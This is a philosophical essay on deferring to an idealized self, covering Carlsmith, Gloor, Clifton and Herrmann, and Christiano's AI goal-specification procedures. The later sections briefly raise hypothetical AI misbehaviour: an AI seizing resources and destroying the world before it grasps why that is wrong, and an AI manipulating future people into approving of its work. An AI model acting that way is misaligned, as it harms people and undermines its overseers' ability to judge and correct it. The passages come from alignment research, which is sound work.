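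Some utilitarians try to explain how we know what is good by identifying goodness with valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience, which they think we know directly. Carlsmith thinks this still doesn't explain how facts about value outside the natural world could influence anyone's beliefs. A commenter on his essay, probably Wei Dai, replied that an explanation might exist even if humans were not clever enough to have found it. This is a reasonable defence of realism, but it doesn't much help someone deciding how far to trust her idealized self. She needs some reason to think that her judgements are connected with independent values, and the possibility of an explanation is a weak one.

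Realists who identify the good with natural facts, such as what keeps people healthy, have less of a problem. People can learn such facts from experience, as Lonnie learns that clear liquids make him feel better. Carlsmith thinks the disagreement between this kind of realism and subjectivism is mostly about terminology.

A subjectivist can say that the idealized self's judgement is evidence about what the person already cares about, once we remove her mistakes about means. Alfred already wants a conscious animal to be happy. His idealized self doesn't create this desire and can be right or wrong about how to satisfy it. So the natural reason for idealizing applies, because what would satisfy the desire doesn't depend on what anyone thinks would satisfy it. A subjectivist can therefore use the heuristic even if she has given up the definition.

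This account helps less when a person's ends conflict. If nothing in Francene's present attitudes favours dropping one of her three preferences, her idealized self's decision to drop one is evidence only of how she would resolve the conflict under certain conditions, not of what she cares about now. She might well be interested in that, but she would need a further reason to go along with the decision. An idealizing subjectivist can say that the decision makes one city better relative to her, but then faces Enoch's question about why it should.

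Someone undecided between these views can't say exactly what the heuristic tracks, but she may not need to. If there are independent values, she may hope that a calmer, better informed version of herself would detect them better. If there aren't, that version would at least know more about how to get what she cares about.

### An interim metaethics

One participant, probably Wei Dai, suggested that idealizing subjectivism might be an "interim meta-ethics", a placeholder until people work out the real nature of morality. To support this, he said a similar view might have been useful in mathematics and science when people were much more confused about those subjects.

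Carlsmith replied that he used to think of idealizing subjectivism in this way. He had expected it to do acceptably under each of the three views he distinguishes:

- If values are independent of a person's attitudes but her idealized attitudes always match them, idealizing leads her to the truth.
- If values are independent and her idealized attitudes may be mistaken, she may still be wrong after idealizing, but it was her best chance of being right.
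- If her idealized attitudes determine what is valuable, idealizing subjectivism is simply true.

If this argument works, she doesn't have to estimate how likely each view is, just as a driver who knows that one road is never slower than another doesn't have to predict the traffic. But Carlsmith notes that someone could adopt either kind of realism as a placeholder on similar grounds, so the argument doesn't favor idealizing subjectivism in particular. Whichever view she adopts, she will carry out her idealization procedure, because it is all she knows how to do.

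Lukas Gloor makes a similar case in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last of a series of posts defending moral anti-realism. He describes deferring to moral reflection as discounting one's present intuitions in favour of the values one would have if one were "perfectly wise and informed". He calls this strategy "robust under metaethical uncertainty". If there is an objective morality, a person's idealized values can hopefully track it, and if they can't, she never had a chance of finding it. If there is no objective morality, her idealized values still point to something meaningful to her.

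The claim that she never had a chance seems hasty. Suppose that altruism is objectively right and that an altruist's reflection would include reading the novel that turns people into egoists. Her view is correct today but would be wrong after she reflected. Carlsmith's claim that idealizing is her best chance has the same weakness, because both claims depend on the assumption that reflection tends to correct more mistakes than it introduces. That is plausible if reflecting means getting some sleep and checking the facts, but much less plausible if it means becoming galaxy Joe.

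Carlsmith's three views also omit some possibilities. If Hubin or Lemaire is right that a person's actual attitudes determine what is good for her, an idealized self who has acquired new ends may lead her away from her own good. Another participant in the discussion argued that ethics might belong to groups, which use praise, blame and punishment to shape their members' behaviour. Carlsmith accepted that such views might make better sense of moral obligation than individual subjectivism does. On such a view, the judgment of a thief's idealized self might have no bearing on whether stealing is wrong. The heuristic might still be useful under these views, but the argument doesn't show that it would be.

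Carlsmith himself came to doubt the argument, partly because metaethical questions affect moral reasoning at many points. He therefore thinks it is important to work out which metaethical view is most likely to be true. For example, metaethics affects when people should stop reflecting. Gloor says that if moral realism is true, people should form firm convictions once they know enough to see the right answers. If there are no such answers, a person who waits for them may never reach a conclusion. So a realist and a subjectivist could both defer to reflection but go about it quite differently. Gloor warns that a false metaethical belief can lead someone to reflect in a way that doesn't suit her situation.

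Some people also wager on realism, acting as though it were true despite serious doubts, because they think their actions would matter less if it were false. To Gloor, this wager seems to beg the question when it concerns moral facts that we can't reduce to natural ones. He has more sympathy for a wager on natural moral facts, but thinks it applies only to people who don't already have moral convictions. In either case, someone who makes such a wager is no longer treating the different metaethical views even-handedly.

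Carlsmith also doubts that there is a well-defined idealization procedure for a person to carry out. The participant who was probably Wei Dai asked whether an idealized self should live in a society where people still use morality to signal and coordinate, and what would happen to its desire for status. Carlsmith answered that this was up to the person. He tends to imagine a ghostly version of himself outside society, which at first cares about status as much as he does but loses interest as it comes to see Carlsmith as one creature among many. The other participant didn't see why he should imagine his own idealized self that way unless some normative fact required it. Carlsmith now thinks idealizing looks less like any of his three views and more like an active choice about what to value.

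Gloor gives further examples of such decisions. Someone who spends years reflecting alone may become lonely, but if she brings friends, their values may influence hers. If she reflects in a comfortable retreat while the outside world is paused, there will be no poverty or illness for her to fight. A cause that once seemed urgent might come to feel like a novel she has always wanted to write. Gloor thinks she can't avoid making these judgements. He asks why, if she is qualified to make them before she reflects, she isn't also qualified to form some moral convictions then. He concludes that no single degree of deference is right for everyone.

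Trying to stay neutral about metaethics can also make it harder to correct a person's biases. In an online discussion of another design for specifying an AI's goals, one reader said he liked Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* partly because it was more agnostic about metaethics. The designer replied that Christiano's approach extrapolates from a simulation of the entire person, including her biases and her competition for status. She might become wiser, but she might also stagnate or slowly go mad in such unfamiliar circumstances. The designer preferred to extrapolate only from the standards people implicitly appeal to when they reason about what they ought to do. But this requires a theory of what those standards are and how they determine what is right, and a mistaken theory could lead to bad results. Christiano's approach relies less on such a theory and more on the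 simulated person's ability to notice her own biases.

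## When deferring to an idealized self pays

Christiano thought the heuristic was important if we are badly placed to see directly what is good and if we can describe an idealized self we would trust more than ourselves. His examples of improvements were removing the risk of extinction and some kinds of destructive conflict, and he did not require the idealized self to be vastly more intelligent. He was thinking of humanity at least as much as of individuals, but both conditions also make sense for one person making one decision.

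### Being badly placed

Suppose a nurse comes home from her sixth night shift in a row and writes a letter of resignation. She is so tired that she can hardly follow the news on the radio, and she is in no state to decide whether to leave her profession. Her difficulty in deciding has little to do with the merits of nursing, since she would be just as badly placed to choose a mortgage.

A quarrel causes a different kind of trouble by obscuring what a person wants. Two brothers are dividing their late mother's furniture, and both claim the piano. After three days, the younger brother can't tell whether he wants the piano or only wants his brother not to have it. He has also spent those days working out how to win, so he has had little time to consider which things are worth arguing over.

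Whether someone is badly placed to judge depends on the question. The exhausted nurse can still see that it would be wrong to kick her neighbour's dog, and resting first would not improve her judgment about that.

It also isn't always obvious which position is better. The nurse's exhaustion may be evidence of the harm the job does her. If she decides after two weeks on a beach, the job may look fine because she isn't doing it, so perhaps she should decide during an ordinary working week, after normal sleep. The younger brother may admit in anger that he has always felt overlooked, then go back to not mentioning it once he calms down. Christiano granted that even idealizations that seem simple involve such value judgements.

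### Why the improvements are modest

A person can meet the first condition without meeting the second. The man who has never wanted children may be badly placed to judge fatherhood because he lacks an experience that would change him, not because he is tired or angry. He may reasonably doubt whether to trust the man he would become.

The nurse has better reasons to trust her rested self than Joe has to trust Galaxy Joe. She has been rested many times and knows how her decisions turned out. Sleep also improves her judgement on questions she can check, such as adding up drug doses, and it probably leaves her main aims as they were. Galaxy Joe might do well on the checkable questions too, but nobody has ever been him, and Joe can't tell what the enhancement did to his aims.

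This may explain Christiano's choice of examples. Peace and safety improve a person's circumstances without enhancing her mind, and she can think about what is good because she no longer has to think about staying alive. Christiano has argued elsewhere that we wouldn't have to make people much smarter just because we could, and that we should take such changes slowly. He thinks the moral changes people know and trust come from thinking, talking, and small adjustments over generations.

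One reader in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay drew a similar line. He was willing to trust an improved self above himself as long as it stayed within the bounds of human evolution. Beyond them he expected what the writer R. Scott Bakker calls "crash space", where mental shortcuts fail because the conditions they relied on no longer hold. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and has unlimited patience, and he trusts it more because it is not much cleverer than he is and cannot modify its own mind.

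Another reader pointed out that someone stuck on a philosophical problem while cold, tired and busy would start by getting warm and rested. With more money and time, she might organize a conference. People do these things because they expect to reach better conclusions. The reader admitted that he or she had no strong reason to think this expectation is correct. The fact that many people share it is only weak evidence, since people also expect a drink to improve their judgement.

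The second condition is awkward because the person who must decide whether to trust the improved self is the one in the bad position. The nurse may know that she is too tired to think, but the angry brother may feel that he has never seen things so clearly, and then he won't think his calmer self has anything to add. People partly get around this by making rules while they are still calm, such as never answering an insulting message before the next morning.

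### Ideal Reflection

If the nurse can't wait, she might still try to believe what a better version of herself would believe. Under the heuristic, applied to belief, her credence in a claim (her confidence in it, from 0 to 1) should equal her expectation of the credence an ideal version of herself would have. Suppose that tonight she has a credence of 0.95 that resigning is right, but thinks her ideal self's credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. Her expectation is the average of the two, 0.6, so under this rule she should lower her own credence to 0.6.

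Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, proposed a rule of this kind called Ideal Reflection. Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, often speak of "the" expected value of a project as though it were a fact about the world, although expected values are usually thought to depend on someone's beliefs. Clifton suggests that they could mean the expected value that an ideal version of themselves would assign. This ideal self has only their evidence, but reasons far better and considers vastly more hypotheses.

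Clifton doesn't assume that people can always put numbers on such things, so he states the rule as a comparison. Let X and Y be two unknown quantities, such as total welfare under each of two projects. A person should expect X to be greater than Y if and only if she expects the ideal self's estimate of X to be greater than its estimate of Y.

The rule holds the evidence fixed, so it differs from the familiar requirement that a perfect reasoner's present estimate equal the average of the estimates she expects to have after learning more. It also differs from a full-information standard, since with full information the ideal self would know how each project turns out. Sleep is a small step towards Clifton's ideal, because the nurse can reason better afterwards about what she already knows, even though she has learned nothing new about her job.

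Clifton raises the obvious objection that nobody knows what the ideal self thinks. He is unsatisfied with the answer that we should try to approximate the ideal, because it is unclear what would count as close, why closeness should matter, or how we could tell we were getting closer. He answers instead that we can have beliefs about the ideal self's opinions, as we do about other things we can't observe. For example, a project may seem excellent to a donor, but she may become much less sure that an ideal reasoner would agree when she thinks of everything it would have considered.

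This is a fair answer because it shows how an unknown opinion could affect what we believe, but the result is only as good as our guesses. Clifton expects that people who followed the rule consistently might become far more uncertain about the overall effects of their projects. He thinks the rule gives a good argument for highly indeterminate beliefs, and so for cluelessness, the view that we have no idea which of two actions would do more good overall.

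Clifton raises other difficulties as well:

- To say what the ideal self is, we have to specify how it would reflect, including how it would choose its starting assumptions. He cites Carlsmith's argument that there is probably no uniquely correct way to do this.
- If the idea of an ideal self makes no sense, people who rely on it will have to give something up.
- If the idea makes sense but is indeterminate, our own expectations may become indeterminate too.
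- If we reject the rule, there will still be hypothetical agents to whom we want to defer, and we will have to say which ones.

The last point seems to favour Christiano's modest selves. Clifton arrived at his rule by asking why we should defer to a better version of ourselves and not to the best one. But the best one is the hardest to predict. The nurse has a fairly good idea of what she would think after three nights' sleep, but almost no idea what she would think if she could survey every hypothesis. She can therefore make better use of her rested self's judgment, even though the ideal reasoner is a better judge.

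The rule also leaves open what she should care about. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Clifton's post, observed that people cannot learn from the rule what they value, and that realists and their opponents could both accept it. An ideal reasoner might estimate perfectly how much welfare a project would produce and still not settle whether welfare is the only thing that matters.

### Matching an expert and trusting one

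Philosophers have studied deference to many kinds of expert, and *Deference Done Right* lists highly rational agents and our own future credences among them. One lesson of this work is that you can match the opinion you expect an expert to hold without having good reason to let the expert decide.

Suppose a forager thinks a mushroom is equally likely to be edible or poisonous. She has a friend who tends to misjudge mushrooms. His credence that the mushroom is edible will be 0.2 if it is edible and 0.8 if it is poisonous. She doesn't know which credence he has, so her expectation of it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as her own credence. She therefore satisfies the matching rule, but if she lets him decide, he will eat the mushroom only if it is poisonous.

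A second friend is much better. His credence that the mushroom is edible will be 0.9 if it is and 0.2 if it isn't. Either way, he will be closer to the truth than she is, so she should be glad to let him decide. But her expectation of his credence is 0.55, while her own credence is 0.5, so she breaks the matching rule. To satisfy it, she would have to become two-thirds confident that the mushroom is edible, merely because this friend is slightly better at recognizing edible mushrooms than poisonous ones.

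The numbers in the mushroom example come from *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021), but the mushroom story does not. Clifton could reply that a truly ideal reasoner would have no such quirks. But a self that is only rested or calm might have many of them, so the matching rule is least reliable for the selves whose judgments we can predict best.

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring to base any decision on their opinions rather than our own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. We totally trust an expert if, whenever we suppose that her estimate of a quantity is at least some number, our own estimate under that supposition is at least that number too. The forager doesn't totally trust her first friend, because if she learned that he was at least 0.8 confident that the mushroom was edible, she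 would be certain that it was poisonous. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as our own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

Total Trust allows us to defer to an idealized self even if she is unsure that her own opinions are the expert ones. An older principle, which tells us to adopt an expert's opinions whatever they turn out to be, fails in that case. Suppose the improved self is only 90% confident that she is the self who deserves our trust. If we learn that she is, we should be certain of it, so we can't adopt her 90% confidence. Any sensible idealized self would have such doubts, since she knows that someone could always have added another check to the process that produced her.

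Trust can also be limited to one subject. *Local trust*, a post based on the same work, gives the example of a forecaster, Alice, who is 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% confident of rain. When you learn that she is at least 75% confident, you become 75% confident. When you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, you become only 70% confident, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still rather let her bet for you than bet without her. If a bet is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 72%, Alice will take it whenever she is 75% or 100% confident, and on average those are good bets. But if she tells you she is exactly 75% confident, you will do better to turn it down.

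So a person can regard an adviser as a better judge than herself and still improve on the advice. If the nurse had to leave the decision to either her present self or her rested self, she might choose the rested one. But if she knows what her rested self thinks and also remembers how she felt after the sixth night shift, she may decide better than either self would alone.

### A simple model

Waiting has costs, and the better position may never come. The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that a person who decides now is right with probability *p*. If she defers, she reaches the better position with probability *s* and is then right with probability *q*. Waiting has a cost *c*, measured on the same scale, so a cost of 0.05 is as bad as a fall of five percentage points in her chance of being right. She should defer if

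*s* × *q* − *c* > *p*.

With *s* = 0.9, *q* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.05, deferring scores 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67, which beats deciding now if *p* is 0.5 but not if *p* is 0.75. In the second case, reaching the better position would raise her chance of being right from 0.75 to 0.8, which is too little to justify the delay and the risk of never reaching that position.

The formula lowers the score for deferring by assuming that she has no chance of being right if the better position never comes. This assumption fits an offer that will lapse unless she answers in time. But the nurse could still decide in her present state if she never got any sleep, so in her case we should add (1 − *s*) × *p* to the score for deferring.

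| Chance of being right now | Score for deferring, if failing to reach the better position means being wrong | Score for deferring, if she can fall back on her present judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.745 |

Someone whose present judgement is right 70% of the time should decide now in the first situation and wait in the second. If her judgement is right 75% of the time, she should decide now in both, though in the second situation waiting would be almost as good.

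The model assumes that "right" has a meaning that does not depend on which self is judging, such as an independent fact about value or the fulfilment of what the nurse already cares about. If "right" only meant "approved by the improved self", *q* would be 1 by definition, however bad that self was. The model also assumes that all errors are equally bad, which is rarely true. If the nurse wrongly stays, she can resign next month, but if she wrongly resigns, the hospital may not take her back. This gives her a reason to wait even if the formula narrowly favours deciding now. A man deciding whether to leave a burning house has a reason to act at once, because wrongly staying could kill him.

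Finally, she has to estimate the numbers herself. Angry people tend to put *p* too high. People who dread a decision may put *q* too high, because they like to think the decision will be easier later, and they may leave out the burden of still having to make it.

### When the improved self wants something else

In the model, a single standard determines whether a decision is right, but an improved self might be wiser and also want something different. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) study this combination by asking when people should delegate decisions to AI systems. Their results apply to any agent that is more capable than the person delegating and may not share her values. They point out that we already delegate to such agents when we consult financial advisers whose fees we would rather not pay, and doctors who think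 about our case for less time than we would like.

Their main theorem is about handing over every decision in a wide range. It assumes that the person and the agent she defers to both maximize expected utility, that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of available acts is rich enough. Under these assumptions, she should be willing to hand over every decision only if she would share the agent's preferences after learning exactly what it believed and wanted. Whenever she would then prefer one act to another, the agent must prefer it too.

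This is a very demanding condition. Suppose that the younger brother, once calm, would care a little more about family peace than he does now. His calm self would probably accept some sum of money for the piano that he would refuse now, even if he knew everything his calm self knew. If he were offered that sum, he would not want his calm self to decide. But he may also be about to start a lawsuit that would cost more than all the furniture is worth, and his calm self would certainly drop it. He does better to let his calm self handle the inheritance as a whole.

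Herrmann and colleagues make this reasoning precise for choices between accepting and rejecting a gamble. They take the losses a person should expect from an agent's wrong choices and subtract the gains she should expect from its right ones, both judged by her own values. She should delegate if the result is no higher for the agent's choices than for her own. An agent with somewhat different values can pass this test if its beliefs are accurate enough.

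Besides accuracy and values, Herrmann and colleagues consider reach, meaning the options an agent can get. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Alice can open any of three boxes, each of which might contain a loss. Bob can open the same three and two more that always contain a gain. Her score is −0.11 and his is −1.57, where lower is better, so she should delegate to him even though he is no wiser. Deferring to a later self also changes a person's options. By next week the hospital may have offered the nurse day shifts, or given the post she wanted to someone else.

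These results measure the agent's choices against what the person wants now. That is reasonable for the brothers' furniture, but less helpful to someone who suspects that her present values are mistaken. A realist could treat the facts about value as something else for an expert to estimate, so the question would again be whether to trust the expert's beliefs. A subjectivist who is unsure of her ends can't appeal to such facts, so she needs some other standard before she can say what she would gain by delegating.

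Joe has learned that galaxy Joe prefers the patterns of light, but he still leans towards the puppies. The theorem implies that as long as he does, he can't consistently want to hand over all his decisions to galaxy Joe. He might still be wise to let galaxy Joe choose his doctor.

People can sometimes learn from experience whether an agent deserves their trust. The extended version, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), considers someone who repeatedly chooses whether to act or delegate and sees how each choice turns out. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning method moved towards the best policy. The nurse can learn this way whether her emails improve if she leaves them until morning. But trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise, and she will make decisions like resigning from nursing too rarely to learn much from the results.

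### Imagining advice and getting it

Asking "What would I think if I were rested?" takes a minute, and the nurse can do it at once instead of waiting until she has slept. But her exhausted mind has to supply the answer. If she has forgotten that the hospital promised her a transfer in the spring, her imagined rested self will have forgotten it too.

We can use the earlier numbers to calculate what she gains by actually resting. She thought that her credence in favour of resigning would be either 0.9 or 0.3 if she were thinking properly. Suppose that sleep would let her think properly, and that either credence would deserve her trust. If she only imagines her rested self, she averages the two credences to 0.6, still posts the letter, and by her own estimate has a 60% chance of being right. If she sleeps first, she will find out which credence she has. Half the time it will be 0.9, so she will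 resign and be right with probability 0.9. The other half it will be 0.3, so she will stay and be right with probability 0.7. Her overall chance of being right is then 80%. With the same risk and penalty for waiting as before, deferring scores 0.67, compared with 0.6 for posting the letter now.

Someone who already knew what she would think after resting would learn nothing by sleeping on a decision, and could act on the prediction tonight. This is the idea behind the original reflection principle, under which we should adopt a belief now if we know our future self will hold it. The principle is reasonable if the future self is merely rested. But an altruist who knows that a novel would make her an egoist also knows what her future self will believe, and she has no obvious reason to believe it today.

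When the idealized self is drastically improved, we can usually only imagine its advice, and our guesses are least reliable, but the exercise may still be useful. One reader of Carlsmith's essay recommended an imaginary idealized adviser for reducing harmful biases and getting more done, but offered no evidence. Carlsmith says that much of his own use of such advisers is a way to connect with what he already values and strengthen it. For this purpose, the imagined advice needn't be an accurate prediction. A man who asks what a kinder version of himself would say to his brother may remember that he loves his brother, even if that version would have said something else.

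Imagining an idealized self can also help someone decide whether to wait. If the nurse can't think of any plausible rested self who would keep the job, waiting a week probably won't help her much. If some would keep it and others wouldn't, she has a good reason to hold her resignation letter until she has slept.

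## Idealizing in small steps

If the nurse waits to decide until she has slept, she takes a small step towards an idealized self. Once rested, she could choose another step, such as spending a day with a friend who left nursing five years ago, and then choose again. In his comment on *On the limits of idealized values*, Christiano recommended idealizing in steps like these as a safeguard against procedures that are merely self-ratifying.

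Requiring each self to approve the next in advance rules out the most obvious kind of brainwashing. If a brainwasher makes someone love paperclips, she will be glad of it afterwards, but she would have refused beforehand.

However, approval beforehand means little if the change is large. Joe might agree to become galaxy Joe because he wants to know everything, with no idea what else he would come to want. If he agrees only to a slightly better memory, he can predict fairly well what he will be like. After the change, he will know more about what such improvements do to him, so he can better choose the next one, as Christiano hoped.

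Idealizing in small steps means nobody has to choose the whole procedure at the start. Someone who can't decide whether to set up a moral parliament can leave the decision to a slightly wiser self, who may leave it to another. One reader called this strategy "passing-the-buck". Even if each self is a better judge than the one before, one of them must eventually answer the question.

### A person with an unlimited computer

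Christiano has described two procedures of this general kind in detail, one in 2012 and one with colleagues in 2021. Both are meant to give an AI a goal when nobody can say exactly what is good. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a post on a personal blog, this approach is appealing because we may be able to teach a machine good methods of ethical thinking even if we can't teach it our values. The post adds that we wouldn't want the machine to learn a fixed set of values, because people revise theirs in response to new evidence and ideas.

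The 2012 procedure defines the AI's goal by what a person would eventually decide in an imaginary situation:

1. We take measurements of a particular person's brain and define a model of her as the simplest one that fits the data.
2. We suppose that this modelled person can use a computer with unlimited power. Nobody has to build the computer, since a mathematical description of it is enough.
3. She thinks for as long as she needs to, using the computer in whatever way she likes.
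4. She finally produces a number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible.

The modelled person can simulate the AI and decide how well it is doing, so the number she gives can depend on how the AI behaves. For example, she might give a high number only if the AI replaces itself with a better one she has designed.

Christiano introduced the idea with a simpler example, in which someone spends 100 years thinking about a question. A reader objected that a person shut in a box to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with an unlimited computer would probably begin by building an extremely pleasant place to work. She could also work with a community of copies of herself, copies of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Later she might simulate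 stranger minds, including kinds that people might one day become. The procedure allows her to proceed in small steps but does not require it.

Other readers were not reassured. One pointed out that her first decisions about her surroundings would affect all her later ones, and that making a world from scratch might change her as much as an untested psychedelic drug. She might create an attractive companion and put off the work forever. Another thought that she would have to organize a whole society and stop everyone's values from drifting, including her own, which was far too hard for one person. A third noted that reconstructing worlds like Earth by brute force might involve simulating worlds full of suffering, and that no moral person would do it. The procedure would also presumably fail with a village fool, and it isn't obvious that a reasonably intelligent person would be clever enough.

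No machine could run the procedure, so the AI would have to predict its result. Christiano hoped that it could reason about this much as we do. We can't calculate what the modelled person would decide, but we are confident that she would disapprove of torture. A commenter replied that this confidence comes from what we know about people, not from the definition. If the definition contained only a coded version of the brain measurements, we would still be sure about torture, but a machine that couldn't break the code could not learn this from the definition. Christiano answered that the machine could use our understanding of one another, or ask us. The commenter did not see how asking would work when nobody knows how to define "torture" precisely enough.

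The AI also needs some guidance before it can make good predictions. Another commenter worried that it might begin by seizing resources, which are useful for almost any goal, and destroy the existing world before it understood why that was wrong.

Christiano claimed only that the procedure was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI. He told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with this goal, but that a precise proposal made it easier to say what was wrong.

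### A chain of delegates

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a procedure that starts from ordinary life. Most of their report is about getting an AI to tell people what it knows. For example, an AI guarding a diamond may predict that the camera will keep showing the diamond, but only because a thief will tamper with the camera. They want the AI to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

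We cannot learn what is good in the long run just from honest answers to simple questions. Deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally, for example, might require concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and his co-authors therefore suggest a way to build up to such judgements from ones that people can already make. They offer it as an illustration, not a finished design.

Suppose that the first person in the chain is called Ana. In a simplified world without chance, the procedure works like this:

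1. The AI considers many possible actions, each of which leads to a different possible world. Most of these worlds contain people to whom Ana could delegate, such as herself tomorrow.
2. Ana asks the AI what happens to these people over the next 24 hours and picks the one she would most like to delegate to. If she misses a meal in one world and gets fed in another, she will probably pick the version of herself who has eaten. She doesn't try to work out the long-run consequences.
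3. The AI predicts whom that delegate would pick, then whom the next delegate would pick, and so on for a long time.
4. Later delegates understand more and gradually form opinions about the distant future. The AI chooses its present action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

By default, Ana delegates to a near-future version of herself, because she trusts people who are similar to her. But she might choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely, and she could even choose a machine. In a world with chance, each person would have to choose a probability distribution over delegates instead of a single delegate, which raises further questions about how to combine their judgements.

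This procedure avoids some of the objections to the earlier one. Ana doesn't have to build a world from scratch or risk going mad in a box, because she carries on with her life and can talk to her friends. The AI has some guidance from the start, because people already agree on basics such as being kept safe and fed. It also needs to know very little about what distant delegates will want. Christiano and colleagues think it would be enough for the AI to protect people, acquire resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to work out how to use these.

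Their argument depends on three assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy must be relatively easy, even while the AI is pursuing complicated plans. People must be content to have AI systems mostly wait until humans have worked out what is good. And the people in the chain must be basically reasonable, so idealizing in small steps still would not work for a village fool.

The report compares the chain to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing buckets of water to put out a fire. If each person makes a small mistake in choosing the next delegate, the chain may lead to a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues regard this risk as essentially unavoidable, because people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on a similar chain. If future people can't work out what is good after many generations,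 with whatever tools they can build, the authors see little hope of anyone doing so.

This is a good reply to someone who rejects the chain because it might go wrong. But Ana would not be making quite the same kind of choice as she does in ordinary life, where she has a few plans for tomorrow and can't inspect thousands of possible future selves and pick the one she likes best. If she could, she might well pick one who looked good because she had failed to notice something.

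The report also suggests checking the process by looking at its history. Suppose an AI puts a strawberry on a plate. We may not be able to say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but we can ask where this one came from. If it grew on a plant, which grew from a seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange, then it is certainly a strawberry. We might also be unable to judge a distant version of Ana directly, but we could check that she developed through steps we understand, and so that nobody had replaced her with a machine. But a person with a perfectly normal history can still have terrible values.

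### Delegates who prefer their own world

Ana's delegates might also have interests of their own. A commenter on the 2012 procedure asked what would happen if people's true values turned out to be largely selfish. The modelled person would eventually realize this, and she might then use her control over the AI to benefit herself rather than the people outside. Another commenter worried about an AI that gave everyone equal weight, since simulated people might greatly outnumber real ones and take fewer resources to help. Christiano said that if he discovered he was in a hypothetical situation, he would change his views about the moral importance of people in such situations.

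We could ask the modelled person what she wants *for* the actual person, as Railton does with A+. But if she has become selfish, it isn't clear why she would give good advice.

The delegates in the later procedure might show a milder form of the same bias. Many parents would not wish they had married someone else, even if they would have been happier, because then their children would never have existed. Similarly, a delegate might favour the action that led to her own world because everyone she loves lives there.

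Christiano and colleagues discuss a related problem. If an AI succeeds whenever future people are happy with what it has done, it may find it easier to manipulate them into being happy than to do a good job. Their solution is to have each world evaluated by someone who doesn't live in it. The AI then gains nothing by making the inhabitants easier to please. This should also help with the delegate who is attached to her own world, since someone else would be judging it. But, as Christiano and colleagues admit, the evaluator may have different preferences from anyone who lives there. It is also not obvious that an outsider should decide how good a world is for its inhabitants.

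### Influences that nobody notices

Even if Ana judges each day carefully, she can judge only what she can understand. She can tell whether she has eaten, but perhaps not whether a clever acquaintance has manipulated her. In one of the report's examples, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, that person decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. He never notices anything wrong with his reasoning, so he has no complaint for an AI to act on.

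Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing him with the other people he could have become. Before watching, he had no strong preference between this advertisement and many others. Suppose there were 1,000 of them, and after watching any of the other 999 he would still have thought that making so many paperclips was a bad idea. The pro-paperclip conclusion then looks suspicious, and he can reject it without knowing how the advertisement persuaded him. Christiano and colleagues think this approach is plausible but say that making it precise would be very complicated.

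Averages can also mislead. In the report's example, people slowly go mad in any atmosphere slightly different from the one they are used to. Most of the atmospheres an AI could consider would then drive people mad, so averaging over them would make madness look like the proper result of reflection. To avoid this, the report treats the average only as a presumption that other arguments can override. One such argument is that people are most likely to reason well in conditions like those they are adapted to.

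That would take care of the atmosphere, but unusual conclusions can be right for other reasons. Suppose a merchant in 1700 shares a coach with a man who has escaped from slavery, and their conversation turns the merchant against the slave trade. On almost any other day he would have caught a different coach and kept his old opinion, so the average merchant he might have become is a poor guide. We would say the conversation gave him a reason to change his mind and the advertisement did not, but we can say this only because we have some independent idea of what counts as a good reason.

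### What a chain of approvals proves

Even if each self approves of the next, the first might not approve of the last. Suppose Ana gives 10% of her income to charity. She would be happy to become someone a little wiser who gave half a percentage point less, and each later Ana would feel the same way about the next. After 20 steps, Ana gives nothing, which might horrify the first Ana.

We could require the first self to approve of the last one too, but this would also block changes for the better. Suppose a boy's family has taught him to despise foreigners. He might approve of each journey and friendship that gradually changes his mind, but still be appalled by a description of the man he would become. His case has the same structure as Ana's. We think he has improved and she has got worse because we have views about prejudice and generosity. On the heuristic reading, we can use those views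 to decide how far to trust each process. On the definition reading, if small approved steps are the correct idealization procedure, the last self is right in both cases.

Even if we know what counts as a wrong turn, the risk can add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an independent 1% chance of an unnoticed wrong turn, and that nobody ever recovers from one. The chance that 100 steps all go well is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If checks catch nine in ten of these errors, the risk at each step falls to 0.1%, and the chance that all 100 go well rises to about 0.90.

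| Number of steps | Chance that all go well, without checks | Chance that all go well, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 365 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.001 | 0.37 |

Ana takes a step every day, so she reaches the third row after a year. To have a 90% chance of going 30 years without a wrong turn, she would need to keep the risk at each step to about one in 100,000.

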